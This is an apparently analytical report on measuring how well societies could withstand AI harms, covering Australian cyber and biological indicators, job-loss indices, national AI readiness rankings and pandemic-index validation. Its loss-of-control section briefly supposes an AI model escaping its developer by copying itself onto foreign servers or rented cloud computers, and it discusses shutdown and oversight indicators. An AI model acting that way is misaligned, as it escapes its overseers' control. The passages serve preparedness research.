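Health services bear on both vulnerability and coping capacity. Planning also falls into two categories, since plans for responding to a health emergency count as coping capacity and longer-term planning for such an emergency counts as adaptive capacity.

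The overlap matters most when somebody adds the categories up. Suppose each category is worth a third of a total score, and hospitals make up half of both vulnerability and coping capacity. Hospitals then carry

1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

of the total, although nobody decided that they should.

Gandhi and colleagues rejected a definition of vulnerability as the harm that would occur without any meaningful response. That definition would have removed this problem, but it is hard to use. Suppose an outbreak would make 50,000 people ill if nobody responded, and 5,000 with the response the country actually has. Vulnerability would be 50,000 cases, and the response would prevent 45,000 of them. Only the 5,000 cases could be counted, while the 50,000 would have to come from a model of a disease that may not exist yet. Everyday statistics also count only the harm that remains after a response.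 For example, the share of businesses that suffer cyber incidents, one of the framework's indicators of vulnerability, already reflects whatever defences those businesses have.

Adaptive capacity includes both coping, which means getting back to normal, and changes that transform a system permanently. These can conflict when the normal state was itself the problem. For example, a hospital that restores its old computer network two days after an attack has coped well but may be just as easy to attack again. An earlier abstract by Gandhi and colleagues treated transformation as a separate category, alongside vulnerability and "resilience capital".

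Even similar labels can cover different things. Gandhi and colleagues count screening DNA orders as adaptive capacity, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as a way to resist a shock, not to adapt to one.

### The Australian case

Gandhi and colleagues tried the procedure on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. Australia does not build frontier models and depends heavily on foreign technology. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, at a cost of more than A$1 billion.

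| | Chemical and biological risks | Cyber risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average 4.6); 3.2 infant deaths per 1,000 births (OECD average 4.0) | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had cyber incidents (OECD average 19.53%); 97.1% of people use the internet |
| Coping capacity | 82.2% for disease surveillance (2nd in the world); 61.1% for medical supply chains (15th); two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had trained for such attacks in the past year | 1.8 million software developers on GitHub (19th); a national centre that handles incidents around the clock |
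| Adaptive capacity | 50% for oversight of risky research (2nd); no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale | 70% of businesses report taking preventive measures; 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 |

The percentages with world ranks in the middle column come from the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' preparedness for epidemics. These ratings alone don't show how well the index predicts what happens in a real epidemic.

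Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score, and no label such as "high readiness" either. They named four things that Australia may be able to improve:

- stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies
- screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and training for such attacks
- government bodies' adherence to good security practice
- the capacity of the cybersecurity workforce

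The evidence for these is uneven. The case for DNA screening is strong because no requirement exists, which is clear without figures from other countries. The case for better government security is also strong, because the government set the requirements itself, which makes the target 100%, and the result was 15%.

The evidence on medical supplies is thinner, consisting of a middling index score and a published concern that stockpiles are "generally too small". The workforce recommendation is the weakest. The only direct workforce figure is the GitHub count, and Gandhi and colleagues explain the recommendation by citing the proportion of bodies that meet core security requirements. That is a reason to improve compliance, which is already one of the recommendations. More staff might improve compliance, but so might better managers or newer equipment.

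### Why the figures are hard to read

Gandhi and colleagues considered the lack of a baseline their main practical difficulty. Using existing rankings did not solve it, as Australia's oversight of risky research shows. Australia ranked second in the world with half of the available points, yet anyone there could still buy synthetic DNA from a supplier that was not required to screen orders.

The OECD averages are not a much better baseline. Australia looks worse than its peers on hospital beds, with 46% fewer than the average, but better on infant deaths, with 20% fewer. The Global Health Security Index also ranks its health-system capacity fifth in the world, which is hard to reconcile with its number of beds.

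A baseline derived from the threat would be more useful. Suppose an attack puts 20,000 people in hospital in a week, in a city of five million where 90% of beds are already full. With 2.5 beds per 1,000 people, the city has 12,500 beds, of which 1,250 are free. With the OECD average of 4.6, it would have 23,000 beds, of which 2,300 would be free. Both are far short of 20,000, so catching up with the average would hardly help. The city would need to open temporary wards and move patients elsewhere quickly, and the Australian case has no indicator for how quickly it could do so.

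Several of the data points were old. A 2019 article reported that the Australian military's health command had run no course on chemical and biological casualties since 2012, but the courses may have resumed since then. The national health plan for such incidents dates from 2018, and the COVID-19 pandemic later revealed gaps. The number of Australian hospital beds came from a 2023 source and the OECD average from a 2020 one. Every cyber figure predates the 2026 jump in AI-driven discovery of software flaws. An assessor should print the date beside each figure and mark any that predate the ability they are meant to cover.

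Other figures are recent but doubtful as proxies. Australia has 1.8 million GitHub developers, about one for every 15 people, but the count doesn't show whether 1% of them work in security, which would make 18,000 specialists, or 5%, which would make 90,000. Ranking countries by this count also favours those with large populations. The number of unfilled security jobs would be a better indicator, because it depends on both the supply of specialists and the demand for them.

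Australian businesses reported cyber incidents about 1.6 times as often as the OECD average, which may reflect careful record-keeping as much as weak defences.

A full score can also be weak evidence of capacity. Australia received 100% for its epidemiology workforce because it had at least one field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people, or roughly 135 in the whole country. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity in 2024, when only 15% of government bodies met the required practices. Both cybersecurity results can be right if the index mostly measures whether a country has laws, strategies and institutions.

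Where statistics are unavailable, an assessor can survey people, but the sample has to be large enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a World Economic Forum survey on how prepared countries seem for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had only 409 respondents from 57 countries, or about seven per country. Gandhi and colleagues tried AI grading instead and report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave Australia's 2018 health plan a B- against a NATO standard. AI grading is cheap enough to repeat for every country, which would help with the missing comparisons, but human experts would have to check a sample of the grades first.

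### Loss of control

Gandhi and colleagues considered adding the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system, but left it out because "definitions that enable societal capacity assessment remain underdeveloped". A biological attack has victims in a particular place, and doctors there who treat them. But an AI system that escapes its developer might copy itself onto servers in several countries, and it isn't obvious which background conditions would make one of those countries more vulnerable than another.

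Simons and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2026 by assessing companies that deploy AI agents. Their 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without approval, whether people can halt it, and whether its logs let people check afterwards what it did. A company controls all of these directly, so the definitions were good enough to use. The researchers searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Coverage was best where safety measures were also products Microsoft sells, such as tools that verify an agent's identity. It was weaker on emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed, and disclosure of incidents.

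One of their results shows that counting passages can be a misleading way to score documents. Risk thresholds produced 25 passages, more than any other indicator, but red lines fixed in advance were among the weak areas. Microsoft wrote a great deal about thresholds without making firm commitments. The indicators also suit ordinary agent failures better than a system that nobody can stop.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, deal with that case by starting from scenarios. In one example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers it would need to make the cloud company shut the model down. Each government capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing a model or containing computing power. For every scenario,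 raters judge whether a capability applies, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

The team identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, none of them more than twice. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of them would defeat the whole response. Biological scenarios needed far fewer. Existing institutions could improvise part of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks, but much less of the response to a loss of control.

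If that pattern survives a larger study, it determines how to combine the indicators. A country with 11 of 12 indispensable capabilities would average 92% and still fail. Even if it had all 12, and each worked with an independent probability of 90%, the chance that all of them worked would be

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

Mengesha and colleagues say their specific results are tentative, which is right with so few ratings. They also measured what a government would need, and left it to future audits to measure what any government actually has.

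Some facts about governments' preparations are easy to collect. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. An assessor could check every country for such an entry, which would show that officials have considered the problem but not that they could handle it.

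### A rival built from yes-or-no facts

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. It built the indicators from 130 such yes-or-no facts, as they stood on 31 August 2026. Like Gandhi and colleagues, it gave no country an overall score.

Each indicator has five tiers with set conditions. To reach the top tier for laws and policies, for example, a country must meet six conditions. One is that a regulator has made a decision about a particular AI product, such as a penalty or ban; passing a law does not meet this condition. Because all six are required, a country with many strategies but no enforcement cannot reach the top tier.

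The conference links five of its indicators to catastrophic risks, mainly loss of control. The shares below are for countries in the top two tiers, which it describes as having relatively stable arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
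| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Limits on deployment and on what systems may do | About one-fifth |

This is the broadest comparison of countries on these risks so far, and it provides some of the cross-country data that the Australian case lacked. But it measures how countries govern AI, which is only part of their capacity to withstand it. Rules and reporting channels count only if they mention AI, so a country whose general cybersecurity law would work well for AI incidents gets no credit. None of the 130 facts concerns hospital capacity or medical stockpiles. The indicators from Gandhi and colleagues have the opposite bias, since most of them would be the same if AI did not exist. A good assessment of a country needs both AI-specific and general indicators.

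The conference also relied on public documents, so countries that publish more tend to look more prepared. This may explain part of the lead it found for high-income countries.

### Job loss

Capacity to withstand job loss is easier to measure because economists have studied layoffs for decades. Most research on AI and work scores occupations by exposure, roughly the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of this research, points out that these scores measure what is technically feasible, not which workers are least equipped to cope with losing their job.

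In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index for the second question. It covers 356 occupations that make up 95.9% of the American workforce and has four components: savings that workers can quickly spend, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, the density of suitable jobs where they live, and their age. Some evidence from real layoffs supports each component. In one study they cite, Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. In another, a 10-point rise in skill transferability was associated with earnings losses 1% to 4% smaller. The framework for cyber and biological risks lacks comparable evidence for its indicators.

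Exposure and adaptive capacity were positively correlated, at 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71%) were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million workers, 4.2% of the sample, had both high exposure and capacity in the lowest quarter. Most had clerical or administrative jobs. Mapping exposure alone would not have distinguished them from managers with savings and other options.

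The baseline is again relative, so there will always be a lowest quarter, even if every worker in it could manage a year without pay, and workers above the median might still be unable to cope. Most of the evidence also comes from times when other employers were still hiring. If AI displaced many kinds of office worker at once, the other jobs that suit their skills might be disappearing too. Manning and Aguirre partly account for this by giving more weight to occupations that are officially projected to grow, but those projections could be wrong about the effects of AI.

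Their index describes workers but not the institutions that support them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unemployment insurance and training partnerships among the measures that would absorb such a shock. Two countries with identical workers could fare very differently if one replaced 80% of lost wages for two years and the other replaced 40% for six months. A measure of societal readiness for job loss would need to include these institutions.

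### Damage to public information

Measures for damage to public information are much less developed. The World Internet Conference links this risk to four indicators. More than half of its 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international standards and mechanisms, more than 40% for disclosure and transparency, nearly 40% for public participation and AI literacy, and fewer than 30% for recognising one another's certificates and enforcing rules across borders.

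All of these indicators could improve while people became worse at telling what is true. Researchers could test this ability more directly by showing a harmless false story to people who had agreed to take part in such a study, publishing a correction, and asking them a week later what they believed. If 40% believed the story at first and 30% still did after the correction, the correction would have worked for only a quarter of those misled. Repeating the test each year with the most convincing fakes then available would show whether a country was keeping up as fakes improved.

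The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) may produce some of the missing data. *Navigating the uncharted* describes AISI's Societal Resilience team, which is starting with four risks: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team plans to find out where people use frontier AI, study which groups and systems are most vulnerable, build risk indicators and test possible remedies. It has also expressed interest in monitoring jobs and the information ecosystem. These are still plans, but they address the main weakness of the Australian case, which relied on existing statistics.

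### Who chooses the harms

AISI's four risks hardly overlap with the two in the Australian case, and a country could do well on one list and badly on the other, so whoever picks the risks strongly influences the result. Gandhi and colleagues discuss an objection from Berman and colleagues (2024), who criticised attempts to list all of AI's effects on society. They argued that such lists make very different harms look separate and comparable, as if one could trade some emotional dependence for some fraud. The lists also leave developers to decide which harms matter most, although this is a question of values on which the people affected should take the lead.

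Gandhi and colleagues reply that their framework is neither a classification of AI's effects nor a complete list. But they take the criticism seriously and say that affected communities should help decide which risks to include, and that assessors should be accountable to those communities.

The first part of that reply is weak, because it matters more who chose the risks when the list leaves some out. The two risks came partly from developers' own safety frameworks, and two of the four authors contributed while working at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, though another worked at a government institute. These industry ties don't make cyber and biological attacks a bad choice, but they did make it less likely that harms for which developers have no thresholds, such as lost jobs, would be considered.

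Public participation is the better answer, although people can tell an assessor more about harms they have seen than about an attack that has never happened. Experts also have blind spots. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities planners drew from them. It would be sensible for the public to choose the harms and say how much of each is tolerable, and for specialists to choose the indicators. For example, a town's residents can say how long they could manage without running water, and engineers can then work out which pumps, spare parts and staff are needed to keep outages shorter than that.

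As a further safeguard, Mengesha and colleagues suggest committing in advance to how scenarios should differ. If three yes-or-no features matter, such as whether anyone intended the harm, the assessor has to find a scenario for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations and cannot skip the inconvenient ones. Somebody still has to choose the three features, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would have chosen differently.

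## What national AI readiness rankings measure

AI readiness rankings score nearly every country, and governments use them when they set budgets and write strategies. The two best-known come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to countries in financial trouble, and Oxford Insights, a consultancy that works with governments. Both mainly measure how ready a country is to adopt AI. Some of the things they measure would also help a society withstand harm from advanced AI, but others would make it more vulnerable.

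### The IMF's index

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 countries from 0 to 1, as of 2023. The score is the simple average of four dimensions:

- digital infrastructure, such as internet access and online public services (10 indicators)
- human capital and labour market policies, such as schooling and retraining (11)
- innovation and economic integration, such as research spending and tariffs (6)
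- regulation and ethics, meaning how well the law adapts to digital business and how effective and accountable the government is (2)

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) reports IMF preparedness scores of 0.77 for the United States, 0.76 for Estonia, 0.73 for the United Kingdom, 0.64 for China and 0.49 for India. The IMF scales each indicator from the worst country to the best, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean the United States is 77% of the way to being prepared.

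The four dimensions count equally but contain very different numbers of indicators. Each of the two regulation indicators carries 12.5% of the total, while each of the 11 on human capital and labour carries about 2.3%. As a result, an opinion survey on how well the law adapts to digital business counts more than five times as much as the share of people with social protection. The number of fixed telephone lines also counts slightly more than social protection. The IMF also combined the indicators using another statistical method and got equivalent results.

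The IMF describes the index's focus as "AI adoption preparedness" and says nobody yet knows what institutions an economy needs for AI to be used throughout it. Because several indicators record people's perceptions, the IMF wants readers to use the index to find areas for improvement, not "for ranking purposes". Missing data is another reason for caution. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Taiwan, that had less than 25% of the data for one dimension, but an economy with 30% keeps its score.

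### The Oxford Insights index

The Government AI Readiness Index 2025, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025), covers 195 countries. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", using 69 indicators in 14 dimensions, grouped into six pillars.

| Pillar | Weight | United States | Estonia | Kenya |
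|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 92.50 | 96.00 | 69.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 91.77 | 54.29 | 39.17 |
| Governance | 15% | 82.50 | 90.00 | 70.63 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 92.87 | 99.63 | 62.14 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 88.16 | 46.01 | 35.48 |
| Resilience | 10% | 78.28 | 64.38 | 70.74 |
| Overall rank | | 1st | 21st | 68th |

The weights in the table are inferred from the published scores. They reproduce the totals of eight countries, from the United States to Peru, to within 0.01 points. Computing, data and the strength of the AI industry together account for half of the total, while resilience accounts for only a tenth.

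The resilience pillar comes closer to measuring societal readiness than anything else in either index. It covers how well a government manages the social, economic and environmental problems of widespread AI use, and whether it monitors and prepares for new risks to national security. Kenya ranks 18th on this pillar, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands, but 68th overall. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall despite scoring only 43.15 on resilience. The pillar makes up 10% of the total score, so a country that doubled its resilience score from 40 to 80 would gain just four points overall.

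Kenya's position is not enough to conclude that it would withstand a serious attack better than Canada. Iida and colleagues note that Kenya is the only country in Sub-Saharan Africa in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study AI risks. They also found that 13 countries in the region have strategies that promise to monitor risks, and that four of these describe in detail how they would assess them. Belonging to the network or having a strategy does not show how many engineers a country has who could restore a power grid.

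### Corrections and changes of method

The United States, France and the United Kingdom took the top three places in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, but many of the lower ranks differ between its two versions. Oxford Insights published the first version in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 because the scores were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports the original ranks.

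| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8th | 5th |
| China | 6th | 8th |
| Taiwan | 26th | 31st |
| Philippines | 49th | 43rd |

The corrected report still says the Philippines rose seven places, as it did in the old ranking, but on the corrected figures it rose 13. Oxford Insights had also reissued the 2023 edition two weeks after publishing it, with what *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) calls minor corrections. Anyone who cites a rank should give the date of the version.

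Comparing ranks across years is even riskier, because the method can change. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025, and Iida and colleagues attribute this to growing evidence of its abilities, such as its research output and models. But in the same year they changed the question the ranking was meant to answer, the pillars and most of the structure. To separate the two causes, they would have to score the 2024 data with the 2025 method. They think China's rank is still too low, because outsiders can see little of what its government does.

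In late October 2026, the Oxford Insights website still listed the 2025 edition of its AI readiness index as the latest and was accepting evidence from governments, so the 2026 edition had probably not been published yet. Inviting evidence should fill some gaps, but it also favours governments with enough staff to respond.

### What helps a society and what exposes it

The indicators confirm that these rankings mainly measure adoption. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* compares nine indices and places the IMF's and Oxford's in a group concerned with developing and adopting AI. The 2024 Oxford edition counted AI companies worth over $1 billion, supercomputers, 5G networks and households with internet access. Only its cybersecurity indicator clearly measured protection against attack.

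Many of the facts that national AI readiness rankings measure are also relevant to how well a society would cope with harm. The IMF explains why each of its indicators matters for AI, but an indicator sometimes affects a society's ability to withstand harm in a different way.

| IMF indicator | Likely effect on a society's ability to withstand harm |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | Helps against almost any threat |
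| Retraining and social protection | Helps directly with job loss |
| Education and digital skills | Gives the country more people who can repair systems |
| Adaptability of the law to digital business | Helps if lawmakers are as quick to restrict a product as to permit one |
| Secure internet servers | Helps a little, but the number also rises as more business moves online |
| Wage flexibility | Unclear; employers can adjust faster, but workers may have less protection |
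| Low tariffs and other trade barriers | Makes emergency supplies easier to import, and dependence on foreign suppliers more likely |
| Internet use, mobile payments and online public services | Gives attackers more targets and makes an outage more costly |

State capacity is the most useful component for an assessor, since every emergency plan needs officials who can carry it out. Legal adaptability is promising, but the rankings measure it poorly for this purpose. A parliament that quickly legalised online lending might still take years to give a regulator the power to shut down a dangerous AI service.

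The indicators in the IMF index do not support Levy Yeyati's description of it as having "a laser focus on resilience". Retraining programmes and social protection, the two indicators most directly related to helping people cope with job loss, together make up about 4.5% of the score. None of the indicators covers hospitals, emergency services or the ability to run essential services by hand.

The score can also rise while a country becomes easier to harm. Suppose a government raises its result for online public services from 0.4 to 0.8. That indicator carries 2.5% of the total, so the overall score rises by

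0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01,

which is as large as the gap between Estonia and the United States. If the government closes its paper-based offices at the same time, citizens will have nowhere to go when the online system fails. The index rises by the same amount whether or not the offices stay open.

Government adoption of AI can create risks. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* describes a survey of 60 economies, which found that officials often used AI informally and that access was spreading faster than formal guidance. The paper calls this "shadow AI". Officials who paste confidential records into a chatbot their ministry has not approved create a security problem, but an adoption survey will still count them as AI users.

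Assessors can therefore make practical use of these indices by ignoring the total scores and using only the components relevant to a specific threat. For job loss, the IMF's figures on retraining and social protection are a reasonable start. For cyberattacks, an assessor could use government effectiveness to measure a country's ability to cope, and count reliance on online services as a vulnerability. However, the IMF's figures are from 2023 or earlier, and neither index measures readiness for a specified level of AI capability.

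### How much the rankings disagree

Levy Yeyati compared country scores from five indices, two at a time, and calculated the correlation for each pair. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Besides the Oxford and IMF indices, the five included:

- the news company Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which covers 83 countries and gives much weight to investment, talent and commercial activity
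- Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which covers 36 countries and lets users set their own weights
- the OECD's Going Digital data, which concern digital technology in general.

The average correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.33 when Levy Yeyati added two indices of how countries govern AI. One was *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), which scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. The other was the Global Index on Responsible AI, which takes a human rights approach and covers 138 countries.

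| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Stanford and Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 |

Oxford and the IMF largely agree about which countries have capable governments and good infrastructure, and Tortoise and Stanford largely agree about which have strong research and industry. Most of the disagreement is between these two pairs, so low average agreement across the rankings mainly reflects different uses of the word "readiness".

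Definitions are only part of why the indices differ. When Levy Yeyati compared just the parts of six indices that cover innovation and research, the average correlation was still only 0.58. Between the IMF's and Stanford's, it was 0.02. The IMF's includes tariffs and bank lending, while Stanford's covers research papers, patents and AI models.

Some of the disagreement comes from the samples, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges. Any comparison with the Stanford index uses at most 36 countries. If most of them score well on the IMF index, their IMF scores vary little, which lowers the correlation even if both indices are accurate. The scores also come from different years. A fairer test would use the same countries and the same year for every pair of indices.

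High agreement between indexes can mislead too. Oxford's older edition and the IMF index both used data on online government services, research spending, internet access and government effectiveness, so they were bound to give similar results. Both also partly track wealth. Income per person, together with whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean, accounts for 43% of the variation in IMF scores and 39% in Oxford's. The 0.93 figure also comes from an Oxford edition that predates the resilience pillar.

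### Estonia in three rankings

Estonia's rank varies widely across the indices in Levy Yeyati's tables. It ranks 5th in the IMF's index, 21st in Oxford's, and 32nd in both Tortoise's and Stanford's. Ranking 32nd puts it in the top half of Tortoise's 83 countries but near the bottom of Stanford's 36.

The IMF rank fits a well-educated country that runs much of its government online. Tortoise's ranking favours countries with a large AI industry, which a country of fewer than 1.5 million people is unlikely to have. Many of Stanford's indicators also favour large countries because they are national totals, such as AI patents, papers and private investment.

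Estonia kept its 21st place in Oxford's 2025 edition, with strong results in some areas and weak ones in others. It has the world's highest score for public sector adoption, which covers putting AI and digital services into government, but scores only 46.01 for development and diffusion. It would rank 14th if all six pillars counted equally. On resilience, which covers managing the risks, it ranks only 28th, a weakness that the IMF rank does not show.

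### Why they disagree, and what governments do about it

Levy Yeyati gives five reasons why the rankings disagree. The index builders define AI readiness differently. They rely on the easiest data to get, which favours countries that publish in English and keep good statistics. Their data lags behind the technology by different amounts. They apply one framework to countries as different as Norway and Nigeria. And every index contains a political view of what a good AI future would be, such as one led by start-ups or one with strong regulation.

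The last reason matters in practice because governments can start to "invest for the index". Saudi Arabia's national strategy aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI, and Oxford's 2025 edition ranks it exactly 15th. This doesn't show that Saudi Arabia gamed the ranking, but a government with such a target has a reason to prefer a new strategy document, which counts quickly, to uncounted investments such as hospital generators. Levy Yeyati also mentions anecdotal evidence that Latin American countries have published AI strategies in English to be noticed, even with almost no money to carry them out.

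Levy Yeyati proposes an index that does not rank countries. Every country would measure some common foundations and then add modules that suit its goals, such as economic growth or social resilience. This would reduce the incentive to chase ranks. But a government could leave out a module on which it does badly, so making the resilience module compulsory would be safer for measuring readiness.

Surveys are another alternative to relying on documents. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores central governments' own answers about their strategies, oversight bodies and use of AI. It has no 2025 scores for the United States or Germany, which did not take part. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which Google sponsored, instead surveys people who work in government. Public First's *Methodology* reports 3,335 respondents in ten countries, or about 300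 in each. Even with a perfectly random sample of that size, a result of 50% could be off by nearly six percentage points either way. Staff can say whether anyone follows a strategy, which readers can't learn from its text, but this survey too is about adoption.

### Preparedness for AI that might be sentient

All of these indices treat AI as a tool. In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Rost (2026) asks whether societies are prepared for the possibility that an AI system could feel pleasure or suffering, and so might deserve moral consideration. Rost takes no position on whether that will happen. The case for preparing is that a society would need laws, institutions and trained professionals to handle credible claims of sentience, and these take time to develop.

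Rost cites a survey of 67 specialists whose median estimate was a 20% chance that digital minds would be created by 2030. In another, one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient. Even if they are wrong, courts, doctors and companies will have to deal with people who believe it. Therapists already see patients who grieve when a company changes or shuts down an AI companion, and they have little professional guidance on how to respond.

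The index covers 31 jurisdictions (30 countries and the European Union) as of December 2025. Its total score is a weighted average of six category scores, each out of 100.

| Category | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | 38 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | 17 |
| Institutional engagement | 15% | 20 |
| Research environment | 15% | 50 |
| Public discourse | 15% | 24 |
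| Adaptive capacity | 15% | 50 |

The United Kingdom came first with 49, followed by the European Union with 46.75 and the United States with 45.25. British law already recognises sentience in animals, and a standing committee examines how government policy affects them, which gives the country a model it could extend. Eight jurisdictions scored between 40 and 59, the tier Rost calls "Partially Prepared", and none reached a higher tier. Another 21 were "Minimally Prepared", and Russia and Turkey were "Unprepared".

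Rost's team wrote a marking scheme for each category, and language models used it to give each jurisdiction its first scores, based on information the team supplied. Reviewers, with input from the organisation's advisers, then checked the scores and explanations in several rounds and changed those they thought wrong. Because the reviewers started from the models' answers, they may have anchored on them. No independent experts scored the jurisdictions without seeing those answers, so nobody can calculate how closely separate experts would have agreed.

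For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three scoring runs, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.39 points. If a published score is as noisy as a single run, two scores have to differ by about

1.96 × √2 × 4.39 ≈ 12 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By that test the United Kingdom is not clearly ahead of Switzerland, which is 11th with 37.5. The Netherlands ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published score of 32.35 puts it 19th, but its best run would have put it first.

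Rost accepts that small differences in rank mean little and recommends relying on the tiers, but the tiers are also unreliable near their boundaries. The cutoff between Minimally Prepared and Partially Prepared is 40, which puts Austria in the lower tier with 39.25 and France in the higher one with 40.45. Rost writes that the United States stayed in the same tier in every run, yet its reported range of 38.5 to 50.3 crosses that cutoff.

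The finding that no country exceeds Partially Prepared is more reliable, since the next tier starts at 60 and the highest score Rost reports from any run was 50.4. But repeated runs cannot reveal an error that the models make every time. If the models know more about research in English than about debates in Turkish or Thai, they may underrate the same countries in each run. Rost cites studies in which language models agreed with people when judging chatbot answers or labelling text, but those tasks are much easier to check than a country's readiness for a new moral question.

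Some scores also reflect general government capacity more than preparation for sentience. China received 35 for institutional engagement, the joint fourth-highest score, because it has AI ethics committees, although Rost says these prioritize security, growth and stability. A single underlying factor accounts for 71% of the variation across the six categories. That factor could be a real tendency for well-run countries to do well in every category, or the models' general impression of each country.

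The results are good enough to suggest where to look. Professional readiness scored lower than research in all 31 jurisdictions, by an average of 34 points. People can check that gap directly by asking each country's medical, legal and teaching bodies what guidance, if any, they have published on claims of AI sentience, and linking to every document found. Two people who repeated that search should get nearly the same answer, and a change in the language model would not by itself change next year's count.

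## Testing societal measures against exercises and real shocks

A country with a high readiness score should suffer less when something goes wrong. No AI shock has yet been large enough to test that prediction for whole countries, but COVID-19 tested a very similar one about pandemic preparedness. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which supplied several of Australia's scores in Gandhi and colleagues' assessment, first appeared in October 2019, just before the pandemic.

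### The best-prepared country

Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, built the Global Health Security Index. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers background conditions such as political stability, government effectiveness and public trust. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6.

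Within months, the United States had more recorded COVID-19 deaths than any other country. Comparing totals is unfair to countries with large populations, so Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, used rates. They ranked 36 OECD members by cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of cases that had recovered, all as of 15 May 2020, and then averaged each country's four ranks.

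New Zealand, 35th in the index, came first. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries rated as better prepared in the index tended to do worse.

Some of the data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124% and the United Kingdom's at under 0.5%, which must reflect how the countries kept records rather than how many patients got better. But the same five countries still take the last five places when the recovery rate is left out.

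The date is a more serious problem, because by mid-May 2020 the virus had hit some countries hard and barely reached others. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person (−0.55). Anyone who tests an AI readiness index against the first big incident could easily be misled in the same way.

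### Correcting for age and missing deaths

COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones, and rich countries have older populations. Rich countries also count deaths better, while countries with weak testing and surveillance have counted only a small fraction of theirs. Both facts make well-prepared countries look worse than they were.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, corrected for both in 183 countries, up to the end of 2021. Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

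comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ(*u*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ)

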